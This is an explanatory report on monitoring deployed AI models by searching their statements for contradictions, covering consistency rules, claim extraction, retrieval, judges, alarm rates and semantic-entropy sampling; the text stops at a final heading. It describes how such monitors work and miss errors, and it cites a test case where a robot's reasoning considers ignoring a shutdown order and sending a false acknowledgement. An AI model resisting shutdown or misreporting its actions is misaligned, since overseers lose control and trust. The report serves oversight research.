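# Searching for contradictions in a deployed AI model's statements as a way to monitor its beliefs

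## Beliefs, contradictions and what a contradiction proves

Contradiction search monitors an AI model by comparing its statements with one another. The models are large language models, neural networks that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. A widely used model makes millions of statements about medicine, law, software and other subjects, too many for human reviewers to look up. A second system, the checker, can look for groups of statements that cannot all be true, which is easier than looking up each statement. The checker may be a language model, a logic solver (a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once), or both.

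Often nobody has the right answer to compare a model's output with, which is a more basic problem than a shortage of reviewers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examines three such cases: a superhuman chess engine's evaluation of a position, a forecast of a future event, and a legal judgment such as whether to grant bail. A person who cannot tell whether an output is correct can often still see that two of the model's outputs are inconsistent with each other.

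Software engineers met the same difficulty long before language models. Terragni (2026) recounts in *From Untestable to Testable* that T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed "metamorphic testing" in 1998. In this method, the tester checks a relation between several runs of a program and doesn't need to know the right output for any of them. For example, a tester can check that a program gives the same square for a long number and its negative without knowing what that square is. The main appeal is that an engineer can write such a relation once and use it for millions of automatically generated tests, without supplying any answers by hand.

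### The form of a consistency rule

A consistency rule links questions to their correct answers. If the questions x₁, …, xₙ stand in some relation P, then the correct answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in some relation Q:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with football. A team must survive the group stage to win the 2026 World Cup, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Here P is the fact that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is the requirement that the second probability be no lower than the first. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. If both answers were correct, Q would hold. It doesn't, so at least one answer is wrong. Because this argument uses no knowledge of football, it can't show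 whether the 50% is too high, the 40% is too low, or both are wrong.

A single contradiction shows that the model has made an error, but a model can pass any number of consistency checks and still be wrong throughout, because false claims can be consistent with each other. A contradiction also doesn't show that the model is lying, since a model that has confused two drugs can produce the same contradiction as one that is concealing something.

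How much a violation proves also depends on the rule. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that hold without exception. Any violation of such a rule is a real mistake, but these rules miss some mistakes that looser rules would catch. With looser rules, a human has to check which violations are real mistakes.

### Three claims about a drug

Many contradictions involve more than two statements. Suppose that a model, in three separate conversations, makes these claims about some invented drugs:

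1. Drug A is safe with drug B.
2. Drug B belongs to class C.
3. Drug A must never be combined with any drug in class C.

Claims 1 and 2 are compatible, since class C might pose no danger to people taking A. Claims 1 and 3 are compatible if B belongs to some other class. Claims 2 and 3 are also compatible; together they imply that A and B are a dangerous mixture, which neither claim rules out. The three claims cannot all be true, and they form a minimal inconsistent set because removing any one of them leaves two that are compatible. The inconsistency does not show which claim to remove. If claim 1 is false, a patient may come to harm, whereas a mistake in claim 2 might be a classification error with no consequences.

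A checker that compares statements two at a time will never find this conflict, however good it is at comparing two statements. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that the same gap exists for larger sets, using an argument based on graph colouring. For example, suppose N people sleep in N − 1 rooms, where N is at least three, and there is one claim for each pair of people, that the two sleep in different rooms. Any two of these claims can be true together, but they cannot all be true, because at least two people have to share a room.

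Comparing statements in pairs also produces false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that if one flagged pair is enough to mark a whole set inconsistent, the chance of at least one alarm grows with the number of statements. A thousand statements make 499,500 pairs, so a detector that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would raise about 500 false alarms on a record with no contradictions.

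A large set of beliefs can also be inconsistent even when each belief is reasonable. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagined an author who believes every statement in his book but, having received corrections to earlier books, also believes that some statement in this one is false. Makinson tentatively suggested distinguishing the rationality of each belief from the rationality of the whole collection. A model that answers millions of questions and admits to making occasional mistakes is in the author's position, and this particular inconsistency is no reason for alarm.

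If each of 10,000 independent claims has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 22,000, so proving that the record contains an error somewhere adds almost no information. For three particular claims, the chance of at least one error is only about 0.3% beforehand, and a proof that they contradict each other raises it to 100%. A contradiction search is therefore much more useful if it identifies a small inconsistent set of claims than if it shows only that the record as a whole is inconsistent.

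### Checking each claim as it arrives

A deployed model never stops talking, so the checker has to work incrementally: it tests each new claim on arrival against the claims already in its store, the statement record. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, give this a precise form. Write Bₜ for everything in the record after t answers, and ψₜ for what answer t commits the model to. Then

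Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ ∧ ψₜ

where ∧ means "and". A set of claims is satisfiable if some possible state of affairs would make all of them true. A contradiction is a step at which Bₜ₋₁ is satisfiable and Bₜ is not. An answer of "unknown" adds no commitment, so it cannot cause one.

In the drug example, the record is consistent after the first two claims and becomes unsatisfiable when the third is added. The solver then returns a set of commitments that cannot all be true, whatever else is in the record. Any of the three claims would have triggered the alarm if it had arrived last, so arriving last is not evidence that a claim is false. Having the checker routinely reject the newest claim would be a mistake, because it would protect any error already in the record.

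Working incrementally saves the checker from repeating earlier comparisons, but claim 1,001 still forms 1,000 new pairs with earlier claims and 499,500 new groups of three. The checker must also deal with a contradiction before continuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a set of beliefs that includes all its own consequences will include every statement once it becomes inconsistent. A record that is already unsatisfiable stays unsatisfiable whatever claims are added, so a solver will miss later conflicts unless somebody sets aside one of the clashing claims.

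### What "belief" means here

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a representational account, on which believing something involves having a mental representation of it that plays the right role, and a dispositional account, on which believing something means being disposed to assent to it, to rely on it in carrying out plans, and so on. A monitor mostly sees behaviour, so this report uses a definition close to the dispositional account: a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim or acts on it consistently, however it is asked. This definition leaves open whether the model is conscious. A claim is one statement that can be true or false, taken together with its context, which includes the date, the role the model was playing and the assumptions in force.

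Other researchers use similar definitions. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, look at whether a model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, checks whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models pass more often.

Whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a model is partly an empirical question. If a model's answers on a topic had no consistent pattern, attributing a belief to it would predict nothing. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and predictions of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in a domain, they gave a model 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or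 a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate a single number for the model's apparent degree of belief about each case, then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, but the predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For questions with two possible answers, the only kind tested, the results support treating a capable model's answers as signs of something stable. They also suggest that contradictions from a weak model often mean it had no settled belief to begin with.

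A belief's stability can also depend on which other claims the model finds plausible. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) sort claims into those a model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends judgement. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its Oslo belief more fragile. To score a belief's stability, Dies and colleagues take each other claim the model does not disbelieve as given, and calculate the share that leave the belief's probability above a threshold. They tested 12 models on three subjects. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more under conversational challenge than more stable beliefs with matched probabilities. This is a reason for a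 monitor to record claims that a model finds plausible but does not believe, since they can indicate that a belief is unstable before the model contradicts itself.

### Three things to compare an answer with

The simplest check is to ask the model again whether drug A is safe with drug B and see whether its answer changes. This catches unstable answers but misses any error the model repeats consistently. Comparing the answer with logically related ones can catch some of these errors, because the three drug claims contradict each other even if the model gives the same ones every time.

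The remaining comparison is between an answer and the model's internal state. As a network processes a sentence, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read from these activations whether the network represents the sentence as true. *Logic of Belief Revision* treats consistency as a requirement on beliefs, but many patterns inside a network could meet it, so consistent readings alone don't show that the probe has found a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore also requires accuracy, uniformity across subjects and evidence that the model uses the representation.

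These comparisons can produce different results for the same conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly pick a target from a list and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model which target it had picked. In their example, the target changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, while every answer remains true of both animals. In a version with numbers, GPT-4o, now an old model, switched targets at about 43% of turns, yet the judge found no contradictions in its answers in the main conversation. However, the side question only produces another answer from the model and gives no direct view of the network. Because the target wasn't written down, the model may never have settled on one.

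### Apparent contradictions

A checker will also report clashes that are not conflicts between beliefs. In several of these, the error is in P, because the two questions were not related in the way the rule assumes.

Random variation is different because the rule applies and the answers do conflict. A language model normally picks each next word at random according to its probability, and even the setting meant to remove this randomness leaves some of it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the older model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at that setting, though much of this was variation in wording. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such noise has little effect when the model gives a word a probability near 0 or 1, and a considerable effect between 0.2 and 0.8. If an answer flips from one run to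 the next, the model probably didn't strongly favor either version. One of the two replies is still wrong, and somebody may have acted on it, but the model held no belief in the working sense.

A model role-playing as Darwin may assert that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, but deny it when asked plainly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to test whether a role changes the model's internal representation of truth. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training a Llama model to speak as historical figures raised the score of those figures' outdated beliefs by only 0.05. The increase was 0.28 for falsehoods about historical atrocities in a model with "emergent misalignment", a broad turn towards harmful behaviour after narrow training. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that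 their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, the contrast is a reason to record the role next to the claim instead of discarding everything said in character, since some changes of character affect the model's internal representations as well as what it says.

It can also be unclear who holds the belief. A provider runs many copies of a model at once, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that simultaneous copies with the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs. If each running copy counts as a separate mind, no mind has contradicted itself. Two patients who received opposite advice about drug A have the same problem whether or not the copies count as separate minds.

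Ambiguous wording probably causes reviewers the most work. "Safe" in claim 1 might mean safe at ordinary doses, while the "never" in claim 3 might concern patients with kidney disease. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, examined 937 of the reported violations by hand, and found that only about 62% were genuine. In the rest, a paraphrase had sometimes changed a question's meaning, or two different answers were both acceptable. A monitor with a similar rate would waste more than a third of its reviewers' time, unless it first asked the model what it meant.

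Facts change too. *Logic of Belief Revision* separates learning something new about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. If someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both, and is told that it holds a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she is instead told that somebody has since put a book there, she should not draw that conclusion, because the table may now hold both. Attaching a time to every claim avoids mistaking a change in the world for a contradiction. For example, if regulators move drug B out of class C in March, "B belongs to class C" is true in February and "B does not belong to class C" is true in April.

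A justified revision, finally, involves a real error that the model has already corrected. If it withdraws claim 1 after seeing new trial results, the checker should stop counting that claim against it. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for conversations that keeps withdrawn claims on file, labels them as withdrawn, and records which later conclusions rest on them. If the model had recommended a treatment plan because A was safe with B, these records would show that the plan is now unsupported, even though no two standing claims contradict each other. The reason for a withdrawal also matters. Sokol and colleagues got some 2025 models to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by appealing to friendship and trust, without offering any evidence, and a checker that excused every withdrawal would miss this kind of unjustified change.

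## Recording a model's statements and checking each new one

A checker splits each of the model's replies into separate claims, labels each claim with its date, role and assumptions, and stores it in an index. For every new claim, it retrieves the stored claims most likely to conflict with it and checks whether they do. It then sets aside apparent conflicts that come from updates or ambiguity and sends the rest to a person.

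*LegalWiz* (2025), which looks for contradictions in synthetic legal documents, implements the search and comparison steps of this loop. A similarity search picks candidate sentences to compare with each sentence, and an entailment classifier labels each pair as contradiction, entailment (one sentence follows from the other) or neutral. Pairs labeled contradiction, and pairs where the classifier's confidence is 0.7 or lower, go on to a large language model. Using the more accurate language model only on these pairs saves money, but contradictions that the classifier confidently labels neutral never reach it.

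### Turning replies into claims

If a patient asks about drugs A and B and the model replies, "Yes, you can take them together," the sentence is useless in a record until "them" is replaced with the drugs' names. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a tool that uses a language model to process replies sentence by sentence. It first removes unverifiable content, such as opinions. It then uses the question and surrounding text to resolve ambiguous wording, provided that most readers would probably agree on the meaning. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own.

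In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the source text, but they covered only about 88% of the verifiable information. Another extractor covered 92%, but only 89% of its claims followed from the source. If missing one claim doesn't affect the chance of missing another, a tool with 88% coverage captures both claims in a two-claim contradiction about 77% of the time, and all three in a three-claim contradiction about 67% of the time. The tests used GPT-4o, which is an old model, so a newer one may miss less.

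Some of the losses come from design choices that suit fact-checking better than monitoring. Claimify discards a whole sentence, including any clear parts, if it can't resolve an ambiguity. It also treats recommendations as unverifiable. In the drug example, the model might well phrase claim 3 as advice ("never take A with a class C drug"), and an extractor with this rule would drop the most important of the three claims. A monitor should keep advice and store ambiguous sentences with a warning.

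Missing context causes the opposite problem by making compatible statements appear to conflict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations", without that context, appears to contradict his opposition to regulating something else. When they restored the missing context to Claimify's claims, a fact-checking system's verdict changed for about 12% of them.

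A monitor has to get much of the context it needs from outside the reply. The date is in the server's logs, and the role is usually in the operator's standing instructions to the model. Assumptions are harder to find. If a patient mentioned kidney disease ten messages earlier, an extractor that reads only a few neighbouring sentences will record advice for that patient as advice for everyone.

### Finding the stored claims that might conflict

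Comparing each new claim with millions of stored claims would take too long. The usual shortcut is to have a neural network compute an embedding for each claim, a list of numbers that is similar for claims about similar things. The checker then fetches, say, the 20 stored claims whose embeddings are closest to the new claim's.

Embeddings capture a claim's topic much better than whether the claim affirms or denies something. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) took documents that supported a claim and rewrote only the relevant passage to support the opposite. They made about 63,000 pairs of original and rewritten documents and compared the scores that search systems gave the two versions. When less than 2% of the text had changed, keyword search scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two embedding systems did so in 58% and 56% of pairs, close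 to the 50% expected by chance.

A similarity search will usually place a denial close to the claim it denies, which helps find contradictions, but it can't rank denials above agreements. If the record contains 500 statements that A is safe with B and one that the mixture is dangerous, the 20 nearest claims may all be agreements, and the judge will never receive the conflicting one. A monitor can reduce this problem by storing each distinct claim once, with a count and the dates it was made.

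Indirect conflicts are harder to retrieve. "Drug A is safe with drug B" and "drug A must never be combined with any drug in class C" share only drug A, and a large record may hold thousands of claims about drug A that look more relevant. The checker can use what it finds in one search as the query for the next. For example, it can search for drug B, find that B belongs to class C, then search for class C and find the prohibition.

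### Judging pairs and judging groups

Even if retrieval finds all three drug claims, a judge that reads them two at a time will miss the contradiction, because no two of them conflict. To catch it, the system can show the judge the new claim and all its candidates together, or translate them for a logic solver. Judging a group is harder, and the result depends heavily on the judge. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models descriptions of fictional places whose stated positions could not all be true. GPT-4o recognised the problem in 15% of cases and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in 99%. Reasoning models don't always do this well. On a test with longer chains of premises, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that no open-weight model it tried reached 95%.

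A judge that finds a conflict somewhere among 21 claims must still locate it. He et al. do this by splitting the claims in half and asking the judge whether each half is consistent. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If neither is, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the method holds one half fixed while it shrinks the other, then shrinks the first. With a perfect judge, the number of questions grows with the size of the conflict multiplied by the logarithm of the number of claims.

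He and colleagues compared the splitting method with asking a model to remove the conflicts in a single pass. On groups of about 30 claims with planted contradictions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims in a single pass and 97% with the splitting method. On a second dataset, the single pass did slightly better. Every planted conflict in the first dataset involved just two claims, so the large gain is weak evidence of how well the method handles conflicts like the drug example.

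Judges also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Abrishamchian and colleagues had two language models assess whether each claim and its intended negation could both be true, and the models agreed only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Two human annotators read a sample of 120 pairs. One accepted 90% of the negations as contradictions, and the other accepted 78%.

The checker then sorts the hits, using the dates to recognise updates and asking the model to clarify any ambiguous word. If the checker treats every clash between an old claim and a new one as an update, this step will also miss contradictions in which the model reversed itself when nothing in the world had changed. The checker therefore needs some evidence of the change, such as a regulator's announcement. It sends any clash it can't explain as an update or an ambiguity to a person.

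### Tests of the loop and its parts

The closest thing to a test of the whole loop uses Wikipedia in place of a model's output. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) presents CLAIRE, a language-model agent that takes one fact and searches the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. The agent alternates between searching and judging for up to ten steps, so it can use what it finds in one passage to choose the next query. In one case, a table dated the creation of the title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492. Ordinary fact-checking could stop at that table and mark the date as supported, but CLAIRE kept searching and found other articles showing that the first duke was born in 1492 and received the title in 1515.

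Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes on one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, and it used articles that the researchers already knew to contain several inconsistencies, which makes any search tool look more effective.

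A random sample is more informative for a monitor. Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from across Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, so about half the alarms were real. The other 21 were false alarms, about 3% of the facts with no confirmed contradiction. The confirmed cases imply that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact there, and the true figure is higher if CLAIRE missed some.

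CLAIRE is much less useful without a person to review its results. On a test set of 478 facts, 41% of them inconsistent, its verdicts were right 69.3% of the time, while labelling every fact consistent would have scored 59%. A simpler system that read all the retrieved passages together scored 69.0%, and one that judged each passage separately scored 67.0%. These small gaps may understate the benefit of judging passages in groups, because the test contained very few cases in which grouping could help. More than half of the inconsistencies were conflicting numbers, and only 2.7% were contradictions that a reader had to infer. The false alarms came largely from missing context: two people with the same name, a rounded figure, a fact without a date, or a report of someone's belief taken as a statement of fact.

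*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the judging step alone, with current models. It compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general language model from OpenAI. Decision models choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each. They are cheap to run because they don't write any text. One test, for internal contradictions, had 1,646 items: 891 documents, about half with a planted contradiction, and 755 chains of reasoning, 89 of which annotators had marked as contradictory. The table gives the results for gpt-6-sol and for the best decision model on this test, from Perplexity.

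| Judge | Contradictory documents missed | False alarms on other documents | Contradictory reasoning chains missed | False alarms on other chains | Cost of all 1,646 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 31% | 13% | 63% | 7% | $4.48 |
| Perplexity's decision model | 45% | 5% | 58% | 7% | $0.03 |

These false-alarm rates apply to whole documents, each containing many pairs of sentences, so the rate per pair is probably much lower. The missed contradictions are more worrying. Perplexity's model found 91% of the dataset's contradictions created by inserting a sentence, but only 32% of those created by replacing one. If extraction keeps both halves of 77% of contradictions and the judge catches 69% of those, as gpt-6-sol did with documents, the system would catch only about 53% of contradictions, even if retrieval loses none. The 77% and 69% figures come from different datasets, so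 this estimate is rough.

A monitor can also look for conflicts inside a single response, which requires no record of earlier statements. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner that checks whether the answer follows from that reasoning. In one test case, a warehouse robot concludes in its reasoning that it should ignore a shutdown order and perhaps send a false acknowledgement, but accepts the shutdown in its answer. Santano made most of the inconsistent cases by hand, editing real transcripts from a test of power-seeking behaviour.

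On this benchmark of 60 transcripts, 96% of those the scanner flagged were inconsistent (a precision of 0.96), and it found 71% of the inconsistent ones (a recall of 0.71). It put none of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning in the right category. More than half of the benchmark's transcripts were inconsistent, so precision would be far lower on traffic where inconsistency is rare. When Santano ran the scanner on unedited transcripts from other safety tests, it flagged between 0% and 26% of them, depending on the model and the test. Most of those flags were for missing or very thin reasoning, which may deserve attention but isn't a contradiction between claims.

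### A million claims a day

False alarms become the main problem at the scale of a deployed model. Suppose a monitor records one million new claims a day. OpenAI's models made roughly 6 to 8 correct claims per response, according to *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, so a million claims would come from about 110,000 to 150,000 responses, a small share of a popular service's traffic.

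With 20 candidates for each claim, the judge makes 20 million comparisons a day. If it wrongly reports a contradiction in 0.1% of them, it raises about 20,000 false alarms. If there are also 200 real contradictions and the monitor catches 80% of them, or 160, then about 0.8% of the 20,160 alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, the monitor would need 210 reviewers working eight-hour days, and finding each real contradiction would take more than ten hours of work. For half of the alarms to be real, the judge could make no more than one false report in 125,000 comparisons.

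With an error rate of 0.1%, 20 comparisons produce a false alarm for about 2% of new claims. That is somewhat better than CLAIRE's 3% on Wikipedia facts, so the assumed rate isn't pessimistic. The figure of 200 real contradictions is much less certain. If a model's new claims contradicted its record as often as Wikipedia's facts contradict each other, there would be 33,000 real contradictions a day, and about 57% of the alarms would be real. A developer can find out which figure is closer by having people read only 500 randomly chosen alarms. They would find about four real contradictions if the daily total is 200, and about 285 if it is 33,000.

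If real contradictions turn out to be rare, triage can help. The simplest method is to have a second judge read only the alarms, which costs little because it reads 20,000 items instead of 20 million. If the second judge passed 90% of the real contradictions and 5% of the false ones, about 1,144 alarms would remain, and 144 of them, or one in eight, would be real.

That calculation assumes that the second judge doesn't repeat the first judge's mistakes, but judges often make the same ones. In Liu and colleagues' test of internal contradictions, gpt-6-sol and Perplexity's model were both wrong on half of the items that either got wrong. If the second judge repeated half of the false alarms, 10,000 would remain and about 1.4% of the remaining alarms would be real. Ranking alarms by the judge's confidence also has a weakness, because a judge can be confident when it is wrong. Across all five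 kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 69% of its mistakes.

Grouping the alarms is likely to save more work. One badly worded entry in the record can clash with hundreds of new claims, and a reviewer who sees those alarms together can clear them with one decision. The checker can also ask the model the original questions again with their full context, and drop the alarm if the conflict came from a missing date or an unclear word. Reviewers should then start with the conflicts that could hurt somebody. A conflict over a drug interaction should come before one over an album title, even if the judge rates the album conflict as more certain. This order doesn't raise the share of alarms that are real, but it makes the contradictions left unread less harmful.

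The published checks on realistic traffic that are closest to this method don't use a record of past claims. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a safety report from 2025, describes two such checks on conversations representative of real use. In one, a language model with web access checked the factual claims in each response, and its verdicts agreed with human reviewers' 75% of the time. In the other, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for signs that the response misrepresented that reasoning or the model's actions. It flagged about 2.1% of responses from the new reasoning model and 4.8% from its predecessor, o3. On a separate internal test, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

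OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary from September 2026, reports that the company is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour, including on its internal use of the models, which takes substantial computing power. A search of OpenAI's publications found no account of a running record of a model's statements in live traffic. The search did not cover other developers, and a company could keep such a record without announcing it.

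## Asking the same question many times

A checker can test an answer without any record of the model's past claims by asking the same question several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Each reply is a sample of the answers the model might have given, so if ten replies contradict each other, the model probably had no settled answer. Researchers first used this method, called self-consistency sampling, to improve answers rather than to check them.

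### From voting to error detection

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on maths problems, sampled 40 solutions to each, and took the most common final answer. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. When the model picked the most likely word at every step, it put the stops 40 miles apart because it left out the last 15 miles. Sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25 miles.

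Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the gain. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer by different routes, while incorrect ones reach different answers. Wang and colleagues also found that answers were more often right when more samples agreed, so low agreement could serve as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

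*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) turned this into an error detector for ordinary prose. The method takes a passage the model has written, samples 20 more from the same prompt, and asks a language model whether each new passage supports each sentence of the original. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score.

The method was tested on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly biographies, written by GPT-3. At finding sentences with errors, it scored 93.4 out of 100 on a scale that combines precision and recall, against 87.5 for the best measure based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave its words. Both scores are high partly because 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging sentences at random would have scored 73. On the harder task of finding serious errors in passages that were not wholly invented, the method scored 53.2,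 against 29.7 for random flagging. Using four samples instead of 20 reduced the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Because a sentence can mix true and false statements, *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts.

### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement is easy when the answers are numbers. In prose, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this in three steps:

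1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A language model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

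If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a checker asks ten times for the maximum daily dose of drug A. Six answers say 20 mg, three say 40 mg and one says 80 mg. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, which totals about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten answers were different, the entropy would be about 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. If all ten were 20 mg, the entropy would be 0, even if the true maximum dose were 5 mg.

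This version only counts answers, so it works on models whose internal probabilities are hidden. Another version weights the answers by those probabilities and performs about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models that are now old, using real Google search queries and questions on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and maths. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random correct answer a better score than a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe trained to spot wrong answers.

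The grouping step can raise false alarms. In one case, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The program put the two dates in separate groups, although they don't conflict. A question with several correct answers, such as a request to name a French city, also produces high entropy even when every answer is correct.

Long replies need an extra step because two samples of a biography may cover different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues split the reply into claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then asked each question three times. A monitor that keeps a statement record has already split the replies into claims.

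### Reducing the cost

If a monitor drew ten answers for each of the million claims a day in the earlier example, the model would write ten million extra answers daily. The monitor could reduce this number by stopping early. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. In a simulation, a rule that stopped once the answers agreed needed 19.8 samples on average, and its majority answers were wrong no more often than with all 50. The rule draws the fewest samples when the model keeps giving the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

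A trained probe can avoid the repeated sampling. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each of a set of training questions and labelled each question as high or low in entropy. They trained a probe to predict the label from the activations behind a single answer, which doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. On unfamiliar kinds of question, these probes beat probes trained directly on correctness by about 2 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model, but full sampling still did better. Versions that read the activations before the model wrote its first word also predicted entropy well, so a system could decline a question without generating an answer. Even a perfect probe of this kind would fail to flag a wrong answer that the model always repeated, because the entropy would be zero.

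### Unstable and stable errors

Repeated sampling is well suited to finding unstable errors, which a model makes only some of the time. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that gives different answers to the same question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Sometimes it correctly names the mutant protein KRAS G12C, and sometimes it names G12D. An error is stable if the model makes it every time, perhaps because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address stable errors.

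Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as stable if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the wrong answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely word. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on science questions.

| Detector | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
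| Probability the model gave its own words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| That probe plus one on another model's activations | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy is slightly worse than chance at detecting stable errors. These errors have an entropy of about zero by definition, while some correct answers vary a little and so get higher scores. Using a second model helps because models often have different stable errors. Llama 3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's.

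How useful repeated sampling is therefore depends on what share of the model's errors are stable. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its invented answers on one dataset. If about 12% of errors are stable, the figures in the table imply an overall AUROC of about 0.83. If half were stable, it would be 0.67. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer unstable errors than smaller ones, but about as many stable errors or slightly more. Stable errors are therefore likely to make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

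*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from multiple-choice tests with varied prompts. Uncertainty-based detectors tracked whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct.

### What repetition finds in newer models

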